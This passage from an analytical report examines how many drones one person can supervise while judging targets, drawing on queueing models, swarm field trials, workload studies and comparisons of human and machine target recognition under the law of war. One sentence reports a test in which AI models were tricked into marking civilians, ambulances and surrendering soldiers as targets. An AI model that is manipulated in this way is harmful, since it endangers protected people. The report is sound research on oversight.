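| 20 | 120 | 150% | Grows without limit |

Going from 8 drones to 12 increases the number of decisions by half but makes the average wait six times as long. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 900 metres during the average wait with 8 drones and more than 5 kilometres with 12. By then the picture that prompted the nomination may be out of date. With 20 drones, 120 decisions arrive every hour and the reviewer can clear only 80, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour.

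Real queues differ from this model in several ways. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the mean waits would be half as long, but the reviewer would still run out of time at the same number of drones. If each drone stopped searching until it had an answer, the backlog for 20 drones would level off. However, a third of them would be waiting at any moment, so the 20 would raise only as many decisions as about 13 drones searching without interruption.

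Decisions tend to arrive together, because drones searching the same road find the same convoy. If ten nominations arrive at once, the last waits almost 7 minutes, even if the rest of the hour is quiet. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that waits caused by inefficient attention were longer when operators were busier, and their queue simulation matched experimental data better once it included this effect.

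### How firm is the 70% ceiling?

Engineers who plan for human supervisors often keep utilisation below 70%, the level beyond which Cummings and Mitchell say performance degrades significantly. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (2011), trace the evidence to Schmidt's 1978 air traffic control simulations, in which the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain found a similar decline above 70% in 2007 among people redirecting cruise missiles in flight, and a 2010 study led by Cummings found it again among operators using planning software to control several drones.

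That is reasonable support for a planning rule but weak evidence of a sharp limit. Schmidt's result concerns delay, which climbs steeply in that range in any queue of this kind. In the simple model, the mean wait rises from 1.9 review times at 65% to 3 at 75%, even though the reviewer's performance does not decline.

Lee and colleagues' own experiment found no threshold. They gave 28 students a simplified air traffic task in which each set the speed of incoming aircraft to prevent collisions, and they varied the length of the work periods and breaks. Errors rose linearly with utilisation. Their fitted line gives an error rate of about 28% at a utilisation of 33%, 33% at 70%, and 36% at 90%. The students were beginners, and they made many errors even when they had time to spare, which suggests that they found the task hard.

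Routing aircraft and redirecting missiles also differ from deciding whether the person in a blurred picture is a soldier. The 70% figure limits how busy a reviewer is, but a reviewer can stay below it by looking at each target for less time, so it doesn't guarantee that any one review is careful.

If each review takes 45 seconds and reviews can fill at most 70% of the reviewer's time, one person can supervise nine drones. With 100 drones, the reviewer would face ten decisions a minute, or one every 6 seconds. To stay within the 70% limit, they could spend an average of 4.2 seconds on each.

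### Drones managed and targets judged

The two calculations combine when the same person supervises the flying and judges the targets. In the first fan-out example, each drone took 10% of the operator's time for flying. Judging its targets adds 7.5%, so at a 70% ceiling the operator can handle four drones. With the better software of the second example, flying takes 2.7% per drone and the operator can handle six. With flight software that never needs help, flying takes no time and the operator can handle nine. Across these three cases, fan-out for flying alone rises from 10 to 37 and then becomes unlimited, while the number of drones the operator can handle when also judging targets only slightly more than doubles.

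Flight automation frees time for judgement, up to a point. In this example, it raises the operator's targeting decisions from 24 an hour to 54. But at 45 seconds per review and 70% utilisation, the operator can make at most 56 an hour, however well the drones fly, navigate and avoid collisions. Beyond that limit, each extra drone either lengthens the queue or adds to the pressure to spend less time on each target.

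Whether an operator reaches the limit depends on how often the drones find something. If each of Lasar's Group's long-range bombers required one decision an hour, a single reviewer could judge the targets of 56 of them, not counting the work of launching and supervising that many. An operator whose drones were searching a crowded stretch of front could reach the limit with far fewer than nine.

### Ways round the limit

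The most dependable remedy is to add reviewers. In a primer on queuing theory, Allen (1975) explains that if a customer arrives every 10 seconds and each takes 15 seconds to serve, at least two servers are necessary. Twenty drones produce the same ratio, with a decision arriving every 30 seconds and taking 45 seconds to review. Two reviewers who share one queue would keep the mean wait to 58 seconds. If each took ten of the drones instead, the mean wait would be 135 seconds, because one could be idle while the other had a backlog. However, reviewers who share a queue will more often see a target from a drone whose flight they haven't followed, and will need longer to understand the scene.

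At the 70% ceiling, 100 drones need 11 reviewers. That is far fewer people than 100 pilots, but it is still about nine drones per reviewer. Planners have less research to go on when operators share a fleet. Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators*, built a model that reproduced the results of their experiment with such teams, but they wanted more data before trusting its predictions.

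Another remedy is to have the software nominate fewer targets. It can harmlessly merge five nominations of the same tank or discard anything outside the permitted area. But 100 drones produce 600 nominations an hour and a single reviewer can judge only 56 of them, so the software would have to discard more than 90%. Most of the discarded nominations would probably not be duplicates. Wrongly discarding one doesn't by itself harm a civilian, but the software would then decide most cases instead of the reviewer.

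Grouping drones helps most with giving commands. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that the effort of commanding independent robots grows in proportion to their number, and can grow faster if the operator has to coordinate them closely. The effort can stay almost constant if the operator gives one command to the whole group and software works out each robot's part. In a US military field experiment in November 2021, their system let one user control 174 air and ground vehicles this way, supported by a team that included a commander and a technician.

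Judging targets in groups saves less time, because the vehicles in a column may not all be military and the reviewer still has to check each one. Suppose that 25 of the 45 seconds are spent understanding the scene and 20 assessing the target. Five targets in one scene then take 125 seconds instead of 225, so the reviewer can judge 1.8 times as many. If the reviewer spends only 45 seconds on the whole group, each target gets 9 seconds. The timing of authorisation also matters, because a group decision may no longer hold when the last drone arrives.

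Finally, software can make each review quicker. It might show earlier footage of the target, mark nearby schools and hospitals on a map, or display the relevant limits beside the picture. Halving the review time to about 22 seconds would double the number of drones per reviewer to 18. Reaching 100 drones would require cutting the review time by more than 90%, and a review that short may amount to accepting the software's suggestion.

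Aids do not always save time, either. Olsen and Goodrich warned that when software chooses which robot needs attention, operators may take longer to understand the situation because they don't know why it chose that robot. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the busier scenario, they left drones in the queue longer than people who had the same timeline without the recommendations.

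The gains from these remedies multiply when a force combines them. If filtering halves the nominations and better displays cut a review to 30 seconds, one reviewer can handle 28 drones at the 70% ceiling, three times as many as before. That person would review 84 nominations an hour, and the software would discard another 84 without human review.

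## What trials measured when one person supervised many machines

In the largest field trials, one person directed more than 100 vehicles, far more than a reviewer could handle at 45 seconds per target. This was possible because the person gave orders to whole groups and did not have to judge targets. Smaller experiments show more about how an operator's attention is affected when the number of drones increases or varies.

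The large trials were part of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2017. Two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots and tested them in mock towns on US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the two people who commanded one team's swarm at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

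### Giving orders to groups

The commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature of the town. The commander could turn the miniature, enlarge it and look into it. The mission was to gather intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it.

The commander gave orders as "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. After the commander pointed at the building, central software could choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, which the commander released in stages. On 16 November, a plan of eight tactics launched the first wave within seconds.

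The display also grouped vehicles by giving those with the same tactic the same colour. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, equipment and current task. The display showed only the most relevant objects that the vehicles found, unless the commander asked for all of them.

### Estimating workload every five seconds

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's mental and physical capacity. Researchers can ask people to rate it, but asking during a task interrupts the work, and asking afterwards relies on memory. Adams and colleagues asked for ratings about every ten minutes and used sensors to track workload in between. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise.

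Neural networks estimated mental, physical, hearing and speech workload from 30-second stretches of this data. Every five seconds, software combined these estimates with a value for visual workload, weighting all five equally, into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

The commander couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset, so instead of measuring the visual value, the researchers used an average from an existing model of one person supervising a single large drone. This is a serious gap, because watching the display was probably the most demanding part of the job. The value stayed the same however full the display became, so the overall score could miss moments when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter also failed much of the time, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good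 readings.

Stress probably raised the sensor estimates. It increases heart rate and breathing, which the software partly counted as physical effort even when the commander was hardly moving. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, while the sensor estimates averaged 47. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the sensor estimates do not seem to have understated what the commanders felt.

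Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) showed overload. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the normal estimates alone. At five seconds each, the 377 estimates come to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The abstract says that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which is compatible with this small total because the overload was spread over eight of the twelve shifts. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams explained that overload came often but lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". The longest unbroken spell was 4 minutes 15 seconds.

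Whether such spells matter depends on what the system does during them. A surveying drone can usually wait. But with the 30-second veto that Cummings and Mitchell tested, an on-the-loop system could carry out eight attacks, one after another, in 4 minutes 15 seconds.

Some stretches were also worse than the low average. On 16 November, distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander was overloaded for 16% of that time, compared with 5% of the rest of the shift.

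Software could also use continuous workload estimates to adjust when it helps. In an earlier laboratory study, Adams's group used such estimates to change how much a system did for a person supervising a simulated aircraft, and performance improved. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues reviewed adaptive systems of this kind in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018). They warned that badly timed changes can annoy people or be inappropriate, and that a highly autonomous swarm can leave its operator with too little to do. Adams and colleagues found no underload, although their estimates used a constant value for visual workload, which made very low scores less likely. An adaptive targeting system would need a firm limit on which tasks it shifts to software, or the software would take over judgements just when the commander was least able to check them.

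### Overload did not track the number of vehicles

If the number of vehicles determined workload, the biggest fleets should have caused the most overload. The shift records do not show this.

| Shift in November 2021 | Planned vehicles | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 80 virtual | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 26 virtual | 0% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 virtual | 2.2% |
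| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 virtual | 7.7% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 virtual, two commanders | 0% (one commander measured) |

The highest share of overload came in a shift with only 26 vehicles, all simulated, after rain had forced the team into a hotel conference room. The next shift had the same number of vehicles and no overload. The shifts differed in too many ways for a proper comparison, but fleet size was clearly not the main influence.

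Work the commander had to do by hand seems to have mattered more. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles and the commander had to pick them individually for every order. The same commander once had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people on the ground. The longest spell of overload came on 17 November, when the commander was trying to get orders through to just 30 simulated vehicles while the mobile network kept failing. Talking to colleagues outside the headset also added to the load.

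These accounts support the use of group commands, but they also show how heavily such commands depend on working automation. An operator who can direct 100 vehicles through tactics may struggle with a few dozen when the tactics fail. On another occasion, network delays made the display lag events by half a minute or more, and the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind", one commander recalled. In Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links, operators should expect such delays often.

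The evidence comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. One was overloaded in 4.8% of estimates and the other in 1.7%, but the first also had the visitors' shift and the worst of the network failures. With only two people, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the commanders themselves. New operators might find the work harder, or a better interface might make it easier for them.

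The commander also had a lot of help. People on the ground swapped the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and others watched for safety hazards around the town. Someone also had to walk through the launch area to revive drones that simulated enemy action had disabled.

The trial is good evidence that one trained person can direct a very large group with simple orders, but weaker evidence for 100 real vehicles moving at once. In the first 35 minutes of the visitors' shift, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 only after simulated vehicles joined. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at the same time, but those were simulated. Oregon State University gives a maximum of 250 vehicles at once for the project, which is more than the paper lists for any shift at Fort Campbell. The largest real fleet there,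 140 vehicles, had two commanders, who split the team's part of the town.

### One operator and a dozen colleagues

Taranta and colleagues describe a system from the other OFFSET team, at the defence company Northrop Grumman. One operator used it to control 174 real vehicles, of which 84 were aircraft and 90 were ground robots. The operator used an ordinary laptop and mouse to draw areas, routes and no-go zones on a map and to add gestures that stood for tactics.

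In one mission, the operator prepared the opening phase using nine tactics and 14 sketched marks. A timer first sent three fixed-wing drones to scan the whole area. A minute later, quadcopters began scanning three smaller areas, and a minute after that, ground robots set off along drawn routes to two zones in the north. The operator also marked a landing point for quadcopters with low batteries.

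The supporting team had a commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who looked after the network and the health of individual vehicles, and a field officer who organised launches and recovery with eight or nine support staff. The team had divided the roles according to how much it found one person could handle without overload. Counting a network specialist who also helped, 13 or 14 people ran 174 vehicles, about 13 each. That is a large gain over one pilot per drone, but far below the headline ratio.

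Most of the work was reconnaissance, because the ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. Taranta and colleagues judged that the operator stayed sufficiently aware of the situation, and they postponed a full user study until more tactics were ready. Their trial therefore shows that one person can give the commands, but not how demanding this is over long periods or how much the operator notices.

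### More output, less awareness

Xu and colleagues measured what operators noticed in their FleetScape simulation. Six pilots spent seven minutes with each of three fleets, of 5, 10 and 15 drones. They wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site in the room, alongside a flat map and a status board. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening, for example which buildings had drones at work, how many drones had stopped and why.

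The table gives the average results. Awareness scores run from 0 to 1, and pilots rated workload from 1 to 10.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

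As the fleet grew, the total number of points covered rose but the operator's awareness of each drone's state fell, so 15 drones was best for coverage and five for awareness. The drop in points covered per drone may partly reflect a shortage of points, since the site had only 532 and the largest fleet covered about 90% of them.

Pilots also worked differently as the number of drones rose. With five, they rerouted individual aircraft to finish the inspection sooner, but with 15, most left the drones to the software and reacted to alerts. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The study's fan-out calculation gave a limit of 10.6 drones, which Xu and colleagues treat as an upper bound because delays and poor video would make interventions take longer in real flights. Six pilots are too few for precise figures, but the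 drop in awareness between five and ten drones is large.

An early version of the model automatically turned, zoomed in and followed any drone that a pilot selected. This made it quicker to take control, but pilots said they lost sight of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. Pilots also asked to be able to group drones, for example by the building each drone was inspecting, so that they could monitor each group as a unit.

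Grouping drones would probably make a large fleet easier to follow, but it could widen the gap between operators' awareness of the mission, which held up fairly well, and their awareness of individual drones, which did not (the first two rows of the table). That gap may be acceptable for an inspection, but to judge a target, an operator has to know what a particular drone is looking at, how old its picture is and whether its position is reliable.

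### When drones join or drop out

Most experiments keep the number of drones fixed, but in combat the number keeps changing as drones crash, run out of power or hit their targets. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online, 16 for a study of small changes and 18 for one of larger changes.

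Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone disappeared, and afterwards participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared clips with the same number of drones according to how many drones were in the previous clip. For example, a clip of ten drones might follow one with eight, ten or twelve.

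When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to report more workload than those who had seen the same number twice in a row. The effort of watching the larger group seemed to linger. When the number rose slightly, they tended to report the same workload or less, as if they had eased into the larger group. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

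Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change in the number of machines resets the person's mental state. The effects of small changes may have a simpler explanation. If people adjust each rating too little from the previous one, ratings will stay high after a decrease and low after an increase, even if no effort lingers. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, although some participants described relief mixed with disruption when the number dropped.

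The fall in accuracy is the more useful result for planning because it does not depend on ratings. It suggests that an operator who takes over a colleague's drones all at once may miss things at first, and that handing them over a few at a time would be safer. Hunt and colleagues also propose deliberately making large changes in the number of drones to clear lingering workload. Given their accuracy results, this makes sense only for decreases. The task, noticing that a drone had vanished, was also very simple, and software could easily do it. Hunt and colleagues accept that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

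### Explanations compete for attention

Designers often propose that autonomous drones explain what they are doing, so that an operator can spot mistakes. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this with five recordings of simulated search missions, each about 90 seconds long. In each recording, one or two drones reacted to an event and the display showed the reason. A drone might fly lower and slower because its software had detected mist, or start following a person it had found. Each of 78 crowd workers watched one recording, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

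The crowd workers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with scores up to 100. The median ranged from 66 to 72.5 when one drone acted and gave an explanation, and from 74 to 86 when two did so at about the same time. The workers complained most often that things happened too fast. After single events, more than 80% of them had checked the drone's video or wanted to. In two of the recordings with simultaneous events, only about 20% reported looking at the video from both drones.

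More detailed explanations seem to have taken up more attention without adding to reported workload. With brief explanations, 64% of the crowd workers understood both the events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% when a detailed explanation added a box with reasons, flight changes and still pictures. Median workload was almost the same, at 86 and 84.5 respectively. People evidently didn't feel the extra burden, or they coped by ignoring part of the information.

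Every recording included explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. Two events would have been harder to follow than one even without text. The groups were also small, with 78 people divided among five recordings. But the result counts against the assumption that a fuller explanation always helps a supervisor. If two nominations arrive together, a long justification for the first may leave less time for the second. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend putting short labels beside the drone's position on the map and giving priority to events that could endanger the mission.

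### The missing measurement: decisions about targets

None of these five studies combined many drones with real decisions about targets. The OFFSET trials came closest in appearance. Their mock towns used printed tags, similar to the square codes that a phone can scan, to represent hostile fighters, civilians and explosive devices. Software read each tag's number and looked up what it stood for. A vehicle might miss a tag, but a correctly read tag left no doubt about whether it meant a fighter or a civilian.

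Some tags imitated the need for a closer look. According to Taranta and colleagues, a vehicle could read the outer part of such a tag from a distance, but this gave only a general category such as "person". It had to move closer to read the inner part, which showed whether the person was hostile or friendly. In most cases the vehicle's own software handled this step, so it did not test the operator's judgement. In a real town, moving closer may give a sharper picture of a man with a long object on his shoulder but not show whether he is a fighter.

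Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less certain identification could raise the commander's workload by an unknown amount. They expect that even a few live video feeds would raise it further. Their team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, radio capacity was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Indoors there was no live link. A person who has to judge targets themselves would find it hard to do without video, so the display that let one commander direct 100 vehicles left out one of the most demanding parts of a targeting job.

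The number of findings would also be a problem. In one of the Northrop Grumman team's runs, 100 vehicles found about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes. Many were harmless signs and building labels. Even if only one in ten had been a possible target, a reviewer taking 45 seconds over each would have needed 45 minutes to judge those 60.

In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge competition in June 2026, human commanders reviewed targets nominated by software and rejected the white pickups. This is encouraging, but it shows only that people caught some obvious errors during a trial. To find out how many drones one person can supervise while judging targets well, researchers would have to vary the fleet size, use a known mix of lawful and unlawful targets, and record how long each decision took and whether it was right.

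## Which targeting judgements people still make better than machines

To approve a target, an operator has to judge what the object is, whether the law allows an attack on it, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the strike serves the commander's purpose. Researchers have often measured how well software recognises objects, but they have much less evidence on how well either people or machines make the other three judgements.

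| Judgement | What software needs | What a person uses |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Training images that resemble the scene | Eyesight, general knowledge and the surroundings |
| Does the law allow an attack on it? | Reliable signs of a person's status and intentions | Behaviour over time, local knowledge and reports from other units |
| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | Estimates of harm and military advantage, and a rule for weighing them | The same estimates, and a sense of what a reasonable commander would accept |
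| Does the strike serve the commander's purpose? | A current statement of aims and of what other units are doing | Orders, experience and a view of what should happen next |

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Recognition software learns whatever separates one class of object from another in its training images, even if that has nothing to do with the object. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network identified the right type 96.8% of the time in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% of the time in new ones, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

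Shaya then blanked out parts of the images. With the vehicle removed, the network still scored 75.6% in the familiar scenes, because the ground around a vehicle indicated its type. In new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% when the angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees away. Most small drones carry cameras instead of this kind of radar, so these percentages don't apply to them directly, but their viewing angle also changes as they approach a target.

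The US Air Force had run into the same problem by 2021. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that an experimental program trained to find a single surface-to-air missile from a slanting angle failed when it had to find several from almost directly above. The headline of *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the true rate as about 25%. The false confidence may be worse for an operator than the low accuracy, because an operator would naturally use confidence scores to decide which nominations need a closer look.

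Camouflage causes a smaller loss, and developers can recover part of it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (September 2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues tested a detector on photographs of military vehicles, scoring it out of 100 for finding each vehicle, naming its type and drawing a box around it. The score fell from 86.6 for vehicles without camouflage to 56.8 for vehicles under branches, nets or special covers. Most of these vehicles were still easy to see in the close-up pictures, but the detector had difficulty telling one tracked vehicle with a turret from another.

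Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the detector's score to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss, without using photographs of real camouflaged vehicles. Weaknesses like this may therefore not last long once developers know about them.

Software not trained on military images still detects small, distant objects poorly. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of freely available detectors on new pictures from two European military sites. None scored above 10 out of 100 on objects seen from the air and smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The score also penalises badly drawn boxes, such as one that leaves out a tank's gun barrel, so a score of 10 doesn't mean that a detector missed nine objects in ten. The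 study also merged tanks, buses and cars into a single "vehicle" class, and Liezenga and colleagues note that a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

Decoys are meant to fool both people and software. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in Russian trenches. Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, once faked a radio call for help that drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin, who also runs a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should now aim such tricks at automated classifiers too, but he calls the effect on them "my proposal, not an observed result". Neither source measures whether decoys fool software more often than they fool people.

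### People and software on the same pictures

The most recent direct comparison comes from mountain rescue. In July 2026, Büttner, Führer and colleagues, in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*, asked ten participants to find missing persons in thermal images from drones. Each participant had ten seconds per image for about 200 images. The people in the images were often only about ten pixels tall. All ten participants did better than the best automated detector. The five with rescue experience did only slightly better than the five without.

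The scoring may have favoured the participants, because their marks counted if they overlapped a person by more than a tenth, while the detector's usual score requires an overlap of half. The detector took about three milliseconds per image, which was more than 3,000 times as fast as the participants.

In a US Army test in 2021, analysts and software looked for targets across about 700 square kilometres. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*, the software alone was right 44% of the time and people alone about 85%. When the software showed people where to look, they were right more than 95% of the time and took about one hour instead of more than five. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from early 2024, puts accuracy at about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition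 programme, and 84% for human analysts. Much of Maven's training data came from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. The field moves quickly, and both results are too old to show how well Maven performs now.

The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare* reports an interview in which General John Murray, who led US Army Futures Command from 2018 to 2021, said that soldiers who recognised close to 70% of the threats on flashcards often became gunners, while software could exceed 90%. This comparison favours the machine, but 70% was roughly the mark for selecting gunners, not the average score of trained ones, and clear pictures of known vehicles suit software well. Real scenes are more crowded, and iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype* describes an American system in late 2025 that could reliably identify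 single targets but could not yet distinguish several at once.

The people in these tests also worked under easier conditions than a swarm operator would. Büttner's participants looked at one still image at a time and had nothing else to do, and the Army's analysts had hours. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) estimates that a person needs 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres through the camera of a drone flying at 30 metres, while software could take less than a tenth of a second. At those rates, a square kilometre would take a person two hours and software less than 40 seconds.

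Speed can outweigh accuracy when there are many feeds. Suppose ten drones each show a new scene every ten seconds, and an operator needs ten seconds to search one scene. The operator can search only one scene in ten, so even if they find 90% of the people in those scenes, they find 9% of the total. Software that searches every scene finds 50% of the total, even if it misses half the people in each one.

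Software is therefore better at searching a large fleet's images, even if people outperform it on every individual image. A person with time to look properly is probably still better at checking a single nomination, but that advantage varies between images. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, found that people and an older detector largely agreed on which camouflaged people were hard to see. They disagreed at close range, where bold patterns that broke up the body's outline had a particularly strong effect on the detector. A second look by a person is most useful where the person and the software make different mistakes.

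### Who may lawfully be attacked

Software can correctly recognise a person with a rifle without settling whether that person may lawfully be attacked. The answer depends on facts that may not be in the image. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers signs of surrender, injury and participation in fighting highly dependent on context, and warns that a person's status can change quickly.

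People are still better than machines at judging whether a fighter is surrendering. The law protects fighters who clearly show they intend to surrender, as long as they stop fighting and do not try to escape. Suppose a drone's camera shows a soldier standing up in a trench with one arm raised. The soldier might be surrendering, signalling to a comrade or about to throw a grenade. Software would have to recognise the gesture, look for a weapon and follow what happens next. A person does much the same but can also draw on what surrender usually looks like, what the soldier was doing a moment ago and whether others are coming out too.

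Software already has difficulty recognising a gesture of surrender. *Unmanned aerial vehicles for human detection and recognition using neural-network model*, published in December 2024, tested software on drone video of everyday actions. The software missed about a third of the people who were waving their hands, and about a third of those it labelled as waving were doing something else. Waving is only a rough stand-in for surrender, and newer software may do better. The 2025 review *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* reports that people are good at reading body movement, but it found little systematic research on how well they identify threats. People are plausibly better than machines at recognising surrender, but nobody has properly measured the difference.

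Military medics are protected from attack while they do only medical work, even if they carry a light weapon to defend themselves and their patients. They lose that protection if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside that work. From above, a medic may look like any other soldier in a helmet with a rifle. The red cross on an armband may be only a few pixels wide, covered in mud or missing, and the protection doesn't depend on it. A program that relied on the emblem would therefore fail to recognise some protected medics.

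A person can infer more than a machine from behaviour, such as when someone drags a casualty to cover or kneels beside one wounded soldier after another. But a soldier bending over a body may be treating a wound or collecting ammunition. Reports from other units may show which, but the operator needs time to ask for them.

A civilian who owns a gun is still a civilian. An attacker may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and must presume civilian status in cases of doubt. The label "armed person" would be accurate for a farmer with a rifle, but could lead the operator to the wrong decision. The operator needs to know whether farmers in the area carry rifles against thieves or wolves, whether this one has met with fighters, and whether anyone has fired from the field. An operator many kilometres away may not know these things either, and without that local knowledge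 has little advantage over a machine.

Fighters can make all three cases harder to judge. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* describes Russian assaults in civilian vehicles and wounded soldiers sent back into combat on crutches. Software cannot apply a simple rule to civilian cars or crutches, because neither settles a person's status, and people have to think harder about them too.

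General-purpose AI models are still worse than people at recognising who and what should not be targeted. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, in a November 2026 test by the evaluation firm Vals, models shown drone footage often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, makes the broader claim that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. Such failures are well documented in tests, but error rates from combat are much harder to find.

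Israel's reported Lavender system shows how little a single accuracy figure can mean. It rated people mainly on data about their movements, phones and contacts, and reportedly produced a list of about 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* describes the reported 90% accuracy as an unvalidated claim by the operators, who did not specify what it was a percentage of. If it applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Some soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to check a target, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). That is too little time to investigate someone's contacts and history, so a person's ability to understand context would be of little use.

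A fair comparison of people and software would give both the same cases, evidence and time limit. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes a collection of realistic scenarios for examining how autonomous weapons would comply with the law of war, which UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, released in July 2026. Researchers could use such scenarios to test operators who are also supervising several drones.

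### When civilian harm is excessive

Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to property, while military advantage depends on what a strike contributes to an operation. Destroying a tank may matter a great deal during an enemy breakthrough and very little a week later. The law provides no formula for weighing harm against advantage, and states have never agreed on one.

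Experts also disagree. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to weigh civilian harm against military advantage the same way. The usual standard is therefore what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available.

Armed forces have used estimates of civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American strikes that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the highest political level. This threshold did not determine whether the harm was excessive, because even a strike that kills one civilian can be unlawful if it brings almost no military advantage.

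Software can help estimate the expected harm to civilians by combining a weapon's effects with maps, population data and the time of day faster than an operator can, although the estimate is only as good as the data. But it has no agreed set of correct answers from which to learn how to weigh that harm. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

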